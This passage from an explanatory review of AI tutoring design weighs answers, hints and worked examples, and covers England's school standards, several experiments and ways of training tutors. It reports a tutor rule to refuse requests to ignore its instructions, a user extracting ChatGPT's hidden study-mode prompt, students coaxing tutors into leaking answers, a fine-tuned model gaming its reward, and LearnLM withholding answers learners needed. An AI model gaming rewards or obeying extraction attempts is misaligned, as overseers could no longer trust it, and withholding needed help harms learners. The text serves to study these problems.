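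An assistant can also ask learners what kind of help they want. Northeastern University's *Claude Learning Mode Prompt Sample* (2025) reproduces the instructions that Claude supplies for a calculus project. Under these instructions, Claude tutors a student who wants to understand a concept or work through a problem, helps directly with requests for summaries or study materials, and asks a brief question when the student's aim is unclear. If the assistant in the example asked everyone it had flagged, short questions would replace the 70 unwanted hints, but the 60 learners whom the classifier didn't flag would get no benefit.

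A better classifier also doesn't solve the problem of people who need to learn but don't want to. Ben is one of the 700. Even when the classifier is right about him, he will choose the answer if the assistant asks whether he would like a hint or the answer.

### England's standards for school products

A school can assume that most of its pupils' requests concern things they are supposed to learn, and the government has chosen a guided default for pupils in England. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and added a part on cognitive development on 19 January 2026. The aim, according to the department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, is to stop AI from replacing pupils' cognitive development.

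The standards are guidance, not law, and they apply mainly to companies that supply schools and colleges. A company that sells a tutor to a school is responsible for making sure the tutor meets them, even if it runs on another company's model. The part on cognitive development applies to products that learners use, such as tutors and chatbots. It is not aimed at universities, and it doesn't cover a personal ChatGPT account that a pupil opens at home.

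The department expects products not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. Instead, they should start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually, an approach called progressive disclosure. A tutor might first ask how the bus journey divides into parts, then suggest finding the distance for each, and only then show 54 × 3.

The restriction on worked examples is the most debatable part of this. A pupil who sees a complete solution to a different bus problem still has to do their own homework, and a pupil who has never met this kind of problem may need to see a worked solution. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, and the only one it names is reviewing what pupils already know.

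Before explaining anything, a product should ask the pupil to try a first step, describe what they understand so far or answer a question about part of the problem. It should show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt", but the department doesn't define "genuine". A pupil who averages the speeds and gets 237.5 km has plainly tried, while one who types "100" may be trying to unlock the solution or may have no idea how to start. The supplier has to decide how the product treats answers like "100".

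Some school products combine a tutor with other tools, such as a writing aid, that give full solutions more readily. A pupil could leave the tutor and paste the same problem into the writing aid. The department therefore wants suppliers to create friction before a pupil can switch, or to require a teacher's approval. Requiring approval is much stronger, because the pupil can't switch alone, whereas friction could be as little as a confirmation box. ChatGPT's study mode has even less friction when nobody has locked it, since the user can remove it with the backspace key.

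Suppliers should also detect when pupils hand their thinking to the software, and report to teachers how often pupils ask for this and how much of it they get. The department's list of signs includes pressing a button to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of an answer and choosing an option such as "complete this for me". Some of these signs are crude. A pupil who writes a paragraph in another program and pastes it in would be flagged, while one who types out an answer from a phone would not. The reports can help a teacher decide whom to talk to, but they are poor evidence of cheating. Honest pupils may also be discouraged from asking for help if they know that the teacher will see a tally.

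The department calls these rules a minimum and says it may change them as research appears. It also expects suppliers to publish a plan for the product's effect on children's development, including the outcomes they will measure. This is sensible because trials of guided tutors have had mixed results. The rules on answers do not vary by age, so the same default applies to a seven-year-old learning to add and a seventeen-year-old revising calculus. Suppliers will have to work out such details. The University of Oxford is preparing a guide with the department on what the standards mean in practice, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined examples for it.

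### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

Paternalism means restricting what people may do for their own good. An assistant seems clearly paternalistic if it could state the fare in a word problem but instead asks the user about the first three hours. The user may also know things the company doesn't, for instance that she has already solved twenty such problems and only wants to check the last one. With an answer book, she could do that without having to answer questions first.

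One reply is that no default is neutral, so a company that gives answers also influences what people learn. This is convincing when someone pastes in a problem without comment, because the company has to guess what they want. It is much less convincing once the person has written "just tell me the answer". Withholding the answer would then overrule their choice, and the need to set a default doesn't justify that.

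Many learners also choose the restriction themselves, switching on study mode much as they might leave a phone in another room. They may still ask for the answer when they get stuck. Answering at once would make the mode useless, but always refusing would ignore what the learner wants now. Asking for one more attempt and then answering is a fair compromise, especially since the learner can switch the mode off.

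The objection only partly applies to graded work, because a school that locks an assistant for a graded assignment is protecting classmates who did their own work and anyone who will rely on the grade, as well as the pupil who might have copied.

For practice, a school restricts children for their own good, as it does when it makes them attend lessons. Some pupils seem to want this kind of restriction. The idea of a "schools mode" came from pupils who took part in *GenAI in Education: Have Your Say*, according to Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026). Those pupils may not be typical, though, and even pupils who want such a mode in general might resent it the night before a deadline.

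Even when learners are children, restricting their access to answers has to benefit them. The case for the restriction rests partly on evidence that learners misjudge how AI affects their learning, but designers can misjudge this too. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, hints worked worse than explained answers. If the same is true of a particular product, withholding the answer restricts learners and also teaches them less. A company should therefore have results from tests that learners take without AI before it makes guidance hard to turn off, and the less say learners have, the better those results should be.

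The company should also be open with pupils about the restriction, so that they aren't misled into thinking the assistant can't solve the problem. A pupil who knows she is in a guided mode can complain about it or ask a teacher for help.

Adults can reasonably control the setting themselves. For a child's schoolwork, the teacher who set the task is usually the best person to control it, because she knows whether the bus problem is practice in speed and distance or just a step in a lesson about budgeting. She should be able to release the full solution to one pupil without unlocking it for the whole class.

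## Choosing between an answer, an explanation and a hint

A teacher who can release the full solution to a pupil still has to decide when it would help her more than another hint. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, called this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. A pupil who gets too much help has nothing left to practise, but one who gets too little wastes the lesson being stuck. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI and suggests letting students try a task alone before they see the AI's output.

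Even good help takes time away from practice. In a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), included in Walker and colleagues' review, 6,997 American middle-school pupils practised maths on a computer, some with an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, completed fewer questions and did not do detectably better overall on a later test.

### Why beginners gain from worked examples

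A worked example is a problem shown with its complete solution, which the learner studies before trying a similar problem. Many experiments, most of them older than chatbots, have found that beginners often learn more by studying some worked examples than by spending the same time trying to solve every problem themselves.

The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A pupil who has never seen a problem about a two-part journey has to keep track of two speeds, two times and a price while also searching for a way to use them. The search takes up most of her attention, and even if she gets to 1,708 cents, she may not know why her method worked. A worked example removes the search, so she can think about why the solution adds distances and not speeds.

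This benefit shrinks as she improves and can reverse. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Once she knows the method, reading it again teaches her little and takes time she could spend recalling it. Teachers therefore often remove the steps gradually. They might show the whole solution to one problem, leave out the last step of the next, and keep removing steps until the pupil does everything herself.

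Research on feedback also supports giving explanations. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 40 studies of computer-based feedback, which found that explanations helped learners considerably more than telling them only whether they were right or only what the right answer was. It also cites an experiment on vector maths in which explained answers were especially useful to students who knew less beforehand.

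A theory called productive failure seems to recommend the opposite. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) describes its central claim that people can learn more if they struggle with a problem before anyone explains it. The attempt brings to mind what they already know, but it helps only while the struggle stays manageable. The two approaches disagree about how to begin, but in both the learner eventually sees a full explanation, so neither supports a tutor that never gives one.

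### An answer at once, or encouragement first

Cao, Koedinger and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an AI should hold back the answer. They recruited American college students online and analysed data from the 199 who passed attention checks. The students learned about the multimedia principle, the idea that people learn better from text with graphics than from text alone. They worked through 13 tasks, and GPT-5 wrote feedback on each answer they submitted.

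One group got the correct answer straight away, with an explanation and a suggestion for further study. The other group got layered feedback, starting with praise for what was good in their attempt and questions to think about, but not the answer. Students who kept getting the task wrong then got a second layer with the answer and an explanation.

| Measure | Explained answer at once | Encouragement first |
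|---|---|---|
| Test score out of 20, adjusted for the pre-test | 11.24 | 10.40 |
| Felt encouraged (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.39 |
| Felt independent (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.67 |
| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 6.17 | 6.84 |
| Tasks with three or more submissions, out of 13 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Minutes spent on the tasks | 29.3 | 31.1 |

Every difference in the table except time is statistically significant. Test scores differ by 0.84 points (p = 0.02), or roughly 0.3 SD judging by the published standard errors. Students who got layered feedback liked it better and worked harder, but learned less.

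To find out why, Cao and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through other factors the researchers measured. Layered feedback made students feel more encouraged, and students who felt encouraged tended to score higher, which accounted for a gain of 0.22 points. Layered feedback also led to more tasks with three or more submissions, which were associated with lower scores and accounted for a loss of 0.19 points. The analysis detected no effect through mental effort or feeling independent.

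The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the analysis leaves almost all of the effect unexplained. Cao and colleagues suspect that some students rushed through the first layer by trial and error. That may be true, but students who find a task hard also submit more answers, and they would do badly on the test whatever feedback they got. The link with encouragement is uncertain too, because students rated the feedback after taking the test, and those who thought it had gone well may have remembered the feedback more favourably.

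The experiment doesn't support giving the answer to a pupil who has only pasted in the problem, because every participant had to submit an answer before getting any feedback.

The hints were also weak. Although the paper describes the first layer as containing usable hints, the researchers instructed GPT-5 not to hint at the correct answer in any form. For the bus problem, such a tutor could ask what you can learn from the numbers in the question, but not how far the bus goes in the first three hours, so its hint would mainly delay the explanation.

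The groups may also have received different amounts of explanation. A student with layered feedback who got a multiple-choice question wrong and then guessed right may never have seen the full explanation, while the other group got one after the first mistake. The test came straight after practice and repeated the pre-test questions, so it can't show which group remembered more a month later.

### Making learners wait for help

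Fischer and colleagues gave students 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the textbook. Students who had to read for ten minutes before opening the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, which could easily be chance. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, that students would learn more if they had to read first. The difference between the two tutor groups is uncertain (p = 0.066).

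Students with free access read for an average of 5.7 minutes before asking the tutor anything, then asked more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened. Fischer and colleagues think the wait disrupted their studying. But these students also had only 15 minutes with the tutor instead of 25, so they may have had too little help. They also spent the ten-minute wait reading, which is different from trying to solve a problem.

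Singh and colleagues gave 97 graduate students in a data science course faulty code and asked them to write hints for whoever had written it, which meant finding the mistakes. Some students worked alone, and some could look at a hint by GPT-4 whenever they liked. A third group had to write their own hint before seeing GPT-4's, and then revised theirs.

Students who tried first and then saw the AI's hint wrote hints that scored about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than those of students who worked alone. With help on demand, the gain was about 0.75 points. In around 45% of their hints, students working alone missed every mistake, compared with 25% for those with help on demand and 12.5% for those who tried first.

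But these figures measure assisted performance. On the test at the end of the course, students who had worked alone averaged 5.70 out of 10, those who had tried first 5.67, and those with help on demand 4.75. This pattern is consistent with trying first protecting learning, but with only 55 students, the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The two AI groups had 15 and 20 students, so the study would probably have missed any true difference much smaller than one standard deviation.

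Two experiments in the review by Walker and colleagues also found no clear benefit from changing when help is given. Rai and colleagues (2026) gave 90 programming students the same tutor, which offered hints unprompted to some and only on request to others. Both groups improved by about the same amount in computational thinking. Meyer and colleagues (2026) found that delaying AI feedback made no difference to the writing of German secondary pupils.

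In an experiment with 148 adults, Morris and Maes (2026) found that those who waited for AI feedback on their programming wrote more complex code than those who got it at once. However, complex code isn't necessarily good, and writing it doesn't show that someone has learned more.

### Letting software decide, or charging for help

Rotter and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to decide when students should get access to a chatbot. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. This program earned reward for opening the chatbot after a student had struggled, and lost reward for opening it too early or letting a task go on too long. The researchers trained it on simulated students, then tried it with real students in Spain.

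The 105 students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. Some could always use the chatbot, some never could, and for the rest the program allowed it depending mainly on how often they had answered wrongly and how long they had spent. Everyone then played a drawing game to clear the texts from short-term memory and took a test without AI.

| Access to the chatbot | Requests per student | Test score (out of 8) |
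|---|---|---|
| Always | 11.3 | 4.03 |
| Timed by the program | 2.5 | 5.11 |
| Never | 0 | 5.25 |

Students with timed access did better than those with free access (p = 0.014), but no better than those without access. The simplest explanation is that students learned more when they used the chatbot less, since 43% of those with timed access never used it. To show that the timing itself mattered, the researchers would have needed another group that got the same amount of access at random moments.

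The result is also less certain than it looks from the p-value, because all the students in a session had the same kind of access and there were only nine sessions. One unusually tired or able group could have shifted the averages considerably. The experimenters also strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever they could, so students with free access may have relied on it more than they would have at home.

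A designer can also discourage requests for help by attaching a penalty to each one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Each correct solution earned a point. In the middle part of the experiment, one group could give up 0.1 points to learn the position of one object, a second group had to give up 0.18 points, and a third group could get no help. Everyone did the first and last parts without help.

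People offered cheaper help bought it about twice as often as people offered more expensive help, an average of 6.7 times compared with 3.3. Between the first part and the last, speed rose by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute for people with the cheaper help, 1.66 for those with the more expensive help and 1.95 for those with none. This fits the idea that cheap answers replace practice, but the evidence is weak. Even on a lenient one-sided test, the difference between cheap help and no help was significant only at the 10% level.

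The evidence that cheap help left people slower is stronger. In the last part, people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had had none took 92 seconds and were about as accurate. People who had paid more for help took 87 seconds, so a modest price may have prevented the harm.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much each person's skill had changed. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. A tutor might therefore do better to encourage thinking than to limit hints. But people chose how long to think, and those who chose to think longer may have improved faster anyway.

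### What could explain the disagreement

Cao and colleagues found that immediate answers helped, while the plain chat in the Turkish trial did harm. One difference is that the students in Cao's experiment had always tried the problem first, while the Turkish pupils could ask for the solution before thinking. A pupil who has already averaged the two speeds can use an explanation to find her mistake, which she couldn't do if she hadn't tried the problem.

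This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only the experiment by Singh and colleagues isolates the effect of a required attempt, and it was too small to be conclusive. The result from Fischer and colleagues is weak evidence against it, because their students were reading a textbook and had no problem to attempt.

The evidence for explanations is stronger. Besides the meta-analysis, Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Blasco and Charisi (2025) with 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain. Students performed better with a chatbot that explained its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution. The help in the logic puzzles, by contrast, was an answer without any reasoning. But an explanation works only if the learner reads it. The Turkish pupils could have asked the plain chat to explain its solutions, but a pupil who wants to finish will copy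 the final answer.

The trials had conflicting results about who benefits most from AI. Fischer and colleagues found that the gains were mostly among students who had done worse on an earlier test, but the difference between weaker and stronger students could easily have been due to chance. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) describes an experiment in which university students who knew no Python could use ChatGPT while learning it, but not in the test afterwards. Walker and colleagues report that access had no overall effect. Students covered more topics but understood them less well, and those with little prior knowledge fell further behind.

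The kind of task may explain the difference. Fischer's students used the tutor mostly to understand a text, whereas ChatGPT could solve every exercise in the Python experiment. Beginners can benefit most from a good explanation, but they also miss the most practice if the assistant does the exercises for them. So the research on worked examples doesn't show that beginners should get the answers to their own homework.

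Hints also differ in quality. In the study in Turkey, teachers had supplied guidance for each problem, while in Cao's experiment GPT-5 had to avoid pointing towards the answer. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the guidance may matter more than whether a tool has a teaching structure.

Poor hints can mislead even people who have tried first. Singh and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4 hints of varying quality, and most students who saw them failed to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed, including an obvious one about rounding. About 39% of those who had tried first also made their own hint worse in some way when they revised it, for example by giving away the full solution.

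### A procedure for choosing the help

If the rules for the task allow help, a teacher or designer can turn these findings into a short series of questions. No trial has tested the whole series, so parts of it rest on judgement.

| Question | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the learner meant to be practising this skill? | If not, give the answer. | Judgement about the purpose of the task |
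| Has the learner tried? | If not, ask for a first step. | Judgement, with weak support from experiments |
| Does the learner know how to start? | If not, show a worked example of a similar problem, then return to this one. | Good evidence that examples help beginners, but judgement about who is a beginner |
| Is there time for another try after a wrong answer? | If so, give one specific hint, then an explained answer if the learner is still wrong. If not, explain the answer now. | Evidence for explaining after an attempt, but judgement about adding a hint |
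| Has the learner now seen the solution? | Set a similar problem to do alone. | Evidence that recall helps memory, but judgement about when to set it |

An experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), cited by Rotter and colleagues, offers some indirect evidence on the question about time. People did a critical-thinking task and could use a language model early, late, throughout or not at all. Working alone first helped them do the task better when they had enough time, but the experiment didn't measure what they learned from it.

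An assistant can't answer all these questions from the first message. The teacher can tell it the purpose of the task, and the learner can say how much time is left. Asking the learner for a first step helps with the rest, because the reply often shows what they know. But learners can fake an attempt. One student in the experiment by Rotter and colleagues admitted being tempted to give a wrong answer on purpose to unlock the chatbot.

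Now suppose that three pupils, Carla, Dan and Ella, bring the bus problem to an assistant that follows this procedure.

Carla has never solved a problem about a journey in two parts. Her teacher set the bus problem as practice, and she has half an hour. When the assistant asks for a first step, she writes that she has no idea. The assistant shows her a worked example in which a train travels at 60 km/h for 2 hours and then at 80 km/h for 1 hour, and the fare is 5 cents per kilometre. The train travels 120 km and then 80 km, or 200 km in total, so the fare is 1,000 cents. The assistant then asks her how far the bus goes in the first three hours. If she finishes the bus problem, her next one should come without an example.

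Evidence supports showing Carla the worked train example, although England's standards for school products would normally rule out a complete one. The assistant first has to judge whether she is a beginner or just tired. If she had solved three such problems the day before, it should instead ask her to recall how she began them.

Dan has the same homework and answers 1,662.5 cents because he averaged the two speeds. His lesson starts in three minutes, so the assistant explains at once why averaging fails here and shows him the correct solution. That evening it gives him a new journey to work out alone.

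If Dan had 20 minutes, the assistant would first ask him a specific question, how far the bus travels at each speed, so that he could correct the mistake himself. No result here shows that he would learn more from this question than from an immediate explanation, so a designer could reasonably leave it out. Giving him several vague hints would be harder to defend.

Ella's class is learning to budget for a school trip. She needs the bus fare to compare it with the price of a hired minibus, and her teacher has said that pupils may look up the travel costs. Ella hasn't tried to work out the fare, but the assistant tells her straight away that it is 1,708 cents, because she is meant to practise the comparison. If she then asks whether the minibus is the better choice, the assistant should first ask what she thinks.

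## Building a tutor that guides

The assistant could explain Dan's mistake because it recognised that 1,662.5 cents comes from averaging the two speeds. Current models can often work out the source of a mistake in school maths, but a builder can avoid relying on this by putting the solution and the likely mistakes in the tutor's instructions. The guarded tutor in the Turkish trial is a good example to copy, because Bastani and colleagues published everything they told it about one of the problems.

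### Start with the solution and the likely mistakes

The problem is to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The researchers wrote the general part of the instructions, which covered the situations a tutor meets most often. Teachers provided the part about this problem.

| Situation | What the tutor had to do |
|---|---|
| The pupil asks for help without showing any work | Ask what they have done and where they are stuck, and give no help until they reply |
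| The pupil has made a mistake | Point it out, explain why it is wrong, then clear up the confusion or give a hint |
| The pupil is still struggling | Give more information, up to the next step if necessary |
| The pupil asks for the full solution, or tells the tutor to ignore its instructions | Refuse |
| The pupil gives an answer | Say whether it is right, and accept equivalent forms |
| The pupil gives the right answer without any guidance | Confirm it and ask for an explanation |

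The teachers supplied the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps to reach it. They also described where pupils would go wrong. A pupil who says the slope of the first line is 2 has probably read it off the "2x", so the tutor should warn them that the equation isn't yet in a form that shows the slope. If a pupil hasn't started, the tutor should ask what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. A former head of the school's maths department led this work with another maths teacher. The trial used 57 practice problems.

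The plain chat also had instructions to tutor, but these required it to follow the student's instructions carefully and included no solution. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. A tutor that based its hints on those answers would have misled pupils about half the time. Even with a more reliable model, giving it a written solution lets the teacher choose the method that the class has learned.

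Someone also needs to proofread these notes. In the published example, the general part describes a lesson on conditional propositions, a topic in logic, but the problem is about lines. That description was probably left over from another lesson.

For the bus problem, a teacher could work out in advance what the common mistakes lead to.

| Pupil's answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 1,662.5 | Averaged the speeds and multiplied by five hours |
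| 3,325 | Added the speeds and multiplied by five hours |
| 1,134 | Left out the second stretch |
| 244 | Found the distance but not the fare |

The notes should also include other correct methods. A pupil can work out a fare for each stretch and add the fares, 1,134 + 574 = 1,708. A pupil who writes 1,134 may be halfway to the right answer, so the tutor should ask what the number stands for before correcting it.

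*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a tutor given similar notes. Eedi is a British maths platform with multiple-choice questions, where each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. Google's LearnLM model received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception, then drafted messages for human tutors to check. The tutors found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Multiple choice makes such notes easier to provide, because a pupil who types an answer can be wrong in ways nobody has listed.

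Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* that determined students often get the solution from a tutor that has it.

### Write hints at three levels

Cao and colleagues describe the three-level hint sequence that older tutoring software usually uses. A pointing hint shows the learner where the error is. A teaching hint gives the rule for that step. The bottom-out hint gives the answer to the step so the learner can move on.

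Suppose Farah has correctly worked out that the bus travels 162 km in the first three hours. For the second stretch, she adds the two speeds, 54 + 41 = 95, then multiplies by two hours and gets 190 km instead of 82.

| Level | Hint | What Farah still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Your 162 km is right. Look again at the speed you used for the last two hours. | Find out what is wrong with 95 and what to use instead |
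| Teaching | To find the distance for one part of a journey, multiply the speed in that part by the time it takes. | Choose the right speed and multiply |
| Bottom-out | The bus goes at 41 km/h for the last two hours, so it travels 41 × 2 = 82 km. | Add the two distances and work out the fare |

After the pointing hint, Farah replies that 95 must be right because the bus travelled at both speeds. She seems to think that speeds add up along a journey as distances do, so the tutor gives her the teaching hint. She writes 41 × 2 = 82. The tutor confirms this and asks what she wants to do with her two distances. She doesn't need the third hint, the bottom-out hint. If she had written 190 again, the tutor would have given her that hint and then asked why the speed is 41 and not 95, so that she had to think about the answer instead of just copying it.

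The tutor should normally wait for a new attempt before moving to the next level of hint. Cao and colleagues cite studies of older software in which some students rushed through the early hints to reach the last one and learned less. A chat tutor can prevent this by asking for another try, but a pupil who doesn't understand the question needs a clearer hint instead.

A pupil who gets the bottom-out hint for each of the bus problem's four steps has been given the whole solution, so the tutor should count these hints across the problem. A pupil who needs two or three probably doesn't know the method and would be better off with a worked example. The exact number is a matter of judgement, and so is using a hint sequence at all, since the students in Cao's experiment learned more from an immediate explanation.

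### Written instructions and study mode

The builder must then get the model to behave this way reliably. The simplest method is to write instructions that the model receives before the learner's first message. ChatGPT's study mode began this way. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI wrote the instructions with teachers, scientists and experts in teaching. It chose this method so it could quickly change the instructions after hearing from students, and accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently.

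OpenAI didn't publish the instructions in that announcement, but the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print them on the day of the launch. Willison (2025) tried several approaches and got the same text each time, so it is probably genuine, though OpenAI may have changed it since. He posted it on GitHub (simonw, 2025).

These instructions tell the model to find out the user's goals and level, build on what they already know, and guide them with questions, hints and small steps. It must ask only one question at a time and keep its messages short. If the user brings a maths problem, the model must not solve it in its first reply. In a practice quiz, the user gets two tries before the model reveals the answer.

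The main difference from the Turkish tutor is that study mode has no notes on the problem, because OpenAI can't know which problems students will bring. The model has to find the solution and guess the student's mistake by itself. The instructions also don't cover what to do when a student is still stuck on a homework problem after several hints.

The same instructions can work well with one model and fail with another. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze (2025) asked study mode the same question using two models. The o3 model briefly asked him to recall what he had studied about related topics. GPT-4o, which free users had, answered the question almost as it did with study mode off. This was one person's trial of models that are now old, but a builder should still repeat all tests whenever the underlying model changes.

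### Training on examples of good tutoring

A company can also change the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the company collects tutoring conversations and trains the model to predict what the tutor writes next. The conversations in *MathDial* suit this because experienced teachers wrote the tutor's side. SocraticLM, a maths tutor from 2024, was trained on 35,000 conversations that language models produced by playing different roles.

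Good tutoring conversations to train a model on are hard to get. Human tutors are expensive, and paying people to pretend to be students doesn't necessarily help. According to *TeachLM* (2025), Google tried this for LearnLM and found the results too noisy to train on.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at the subject it is supposed to teach. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 14,000 simulated tutoring conversations that had passed an automatic check. Its score fell from 86.8% to 79.5% on a standard set of school word problems, and from 75.4% to 66.0% on harder maths problems. A common precaution is to mix general examples into the training data. For example, *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) combined 150,000 tutoring examples with 208,000 general ones.

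Preference training for tutors works much as it does for ordinary assistants, but it can compare whole conversations as well as single replies. In both methods, the model usually learns from existing conversations. If it later leads a conversation into a situation those examples don't cover, it hasn't been trained to recover.

### Rewarding a tutor for what the student does next

Reinforcement learning lets the tutor practise in conversations of its own. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did this without any human students or raters.

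1. The tutor, a small Qwen model, discusses a maths problem with a simulated student, a small Llama model, for up to 16 turns. Sometimes the student starts with an attempt, and sometimes the tutor speaks first.
2. The student then writes eight complete solutions to the same problem. The share with the right answer is s.
3. A third model reads the conversation. It judges twice whether the tutor revealed too much and twice whether its style was suitable, which includes short messages and letting the student do most of the talking. The conversation passes only if all four verdicts are favourable.
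4. The tutor's reward is r = s + (p − 1)λ, where p is 1 if the conversation passes and 0 if it fails. A conversation that passes therefore earns s, and one that fails earns s − λ.
5. The researchers run eight conversations about each problem and adjust the tutor so that replies from the better ones become more likely.

The penalty λ determines whether the tutor gets a higher reward for giving the answer or for guiding. Suppose the tutor states the solution in one conversation, and the student then gets the problem right 8 times out of 8. In another, the tutor only guides, and the student gets it right 5 times out of 8. The reward for the second conversation is 0.625 whatever the penalty is. If λ is 0.25, the reward for the first is 0.75, so the tutor learns to give answers. If λ is 0.5, the reward for the first drops to 0.5, so the tutor learns to guide.

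The researchers then tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a different model checking for leaks.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (percentage points) | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Preference training | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
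| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| SocraticLM | 15.9 | 40.4% |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to a moderate 0.5 cut leaks by almost three quarters and lowered the student's success by about 5 points. Every tutor trained with a penalty still leaked less than the untrained one and led to more student success, so success and leaks don't always rise together.

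The trade-off isn't smooth, however, since the tutor with λ = 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ = 1. Once λ is above 1, every conversation that fails gets a lower reward than every conversation that passes, so raising the penalty further can't change which of the two gets the higher reward. Some of the differences in those rows may be due to chance, since the researchers report only one result for each setting.

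Tutors trained with supervised fine-tuning or preference training did badly here, leaking answers slightly more often than before training. The researchers think this is because those tutors learned from fixed conversations. But they tried many versions of their own method and report only one version of each alternative, so a better version of either might have done well.

More importantly, the simulated student's success is a poor measure of learning, because the student can still see the whole conversation when it solves the problem again. The researchers acknowledge that a delayed test would be better and that they never tested the tutor on real students.

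A reward can also encourage behaviour that nobody wanted. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, created a score for how well a tutor adapts its teaching to a learner. The tutor planned five activities for each learner, and the score was the average of separate ratings for each choice. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to score better on the cases where a leading model had done worst. The average score on these cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which were which, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

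The fine-tuned model had learned to repeat the best single choice in all five activities. This maximised the average but didn't account for the learner, who should know more by the fifth activity than at the first. Similarly, a tutor rewarded for each good hint could keep giving hints indefinitely, because it would never be rewarded for stopping. A company that trains a tutor this way should have teachers read whole conversations from before and after the training.

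### How Google trains and judges LearnLM

Google combines several of these methods. Its LearnLM team asked schools and education companies what they wanted, and concluded that nobody could define a good tutor for every age, subject and culture. The team therefore trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions it receives (*LearnLM*, 2024). Each training conversation begins with specific instructions, such as not to reveal the answer, and the tutor's messages follow them. Vague instructions did harm because the model learned to ignore them.

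Google also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with raters judging how well replies followed the instructions. The team found this much more effective than fine-tuning alone. The team mixed all this material into Gemini's ordinary training so the model wouldn't lose its other abilities. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini. Ghahramani (2026) says in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that Guided Learning draws on this work and that Google tuned it to put understanding before direct answers.

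At first, Google judged LearnLM mainly by asking experts. Teachers and tutors played learners in 49 scenarios, once with LearnLM and once with a rival, and other experts read the conversations. The readers preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it came from, by an average of 13% on a scale where zero means no preference. But the experts who played the learners had no substantial preference. Some complained that LearnLM was patronising, or that it withheld answers when the student clearly needed them.

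These comparisons show which tutor the experts prefer, but *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) points out that they don't directly test whether the model can keep track of what a student knows. In the tests in *From Solver to Tutor*, which another model judged, LearnLM 2.0 Flash scored higher than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash for questioning (73.5 against 50.8) but lower for explaining (42.7 against 49.9). Training a model to ask good questions may make it less likely to explain.

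Google now also tests whether pupils learn. Its latest report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), describes a trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Half the maths classes used it in some lessons over about eight weeks and ended 0.26 SD ahead of classes with ordinary lessons (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2.1%, partly because pupils were mainly looking for answers in just 5% of conversations.

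The trial can't show how much of the gain came from LearnLM's training, because teachers planned the lessons, pupils worked in pairs, and the other classes had no AI. To find out, Google would have to give some classes ordinary Gemini with the same lesson plans.

For most schools and small companies, written instructions with notes on each problem are the best place to start. Each reinforcement learning run by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues cost only about $400, but the method produced a small tutor that will fall further behind with each new model. Google's team judged it impractical to fine-tune a model for every product and expected developers to keep relying on instructions. Training makes sense for a company that has tested good instructions on a current model, found that they still fail, and can afford to repeat the work.

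### Four failures and how to spot them

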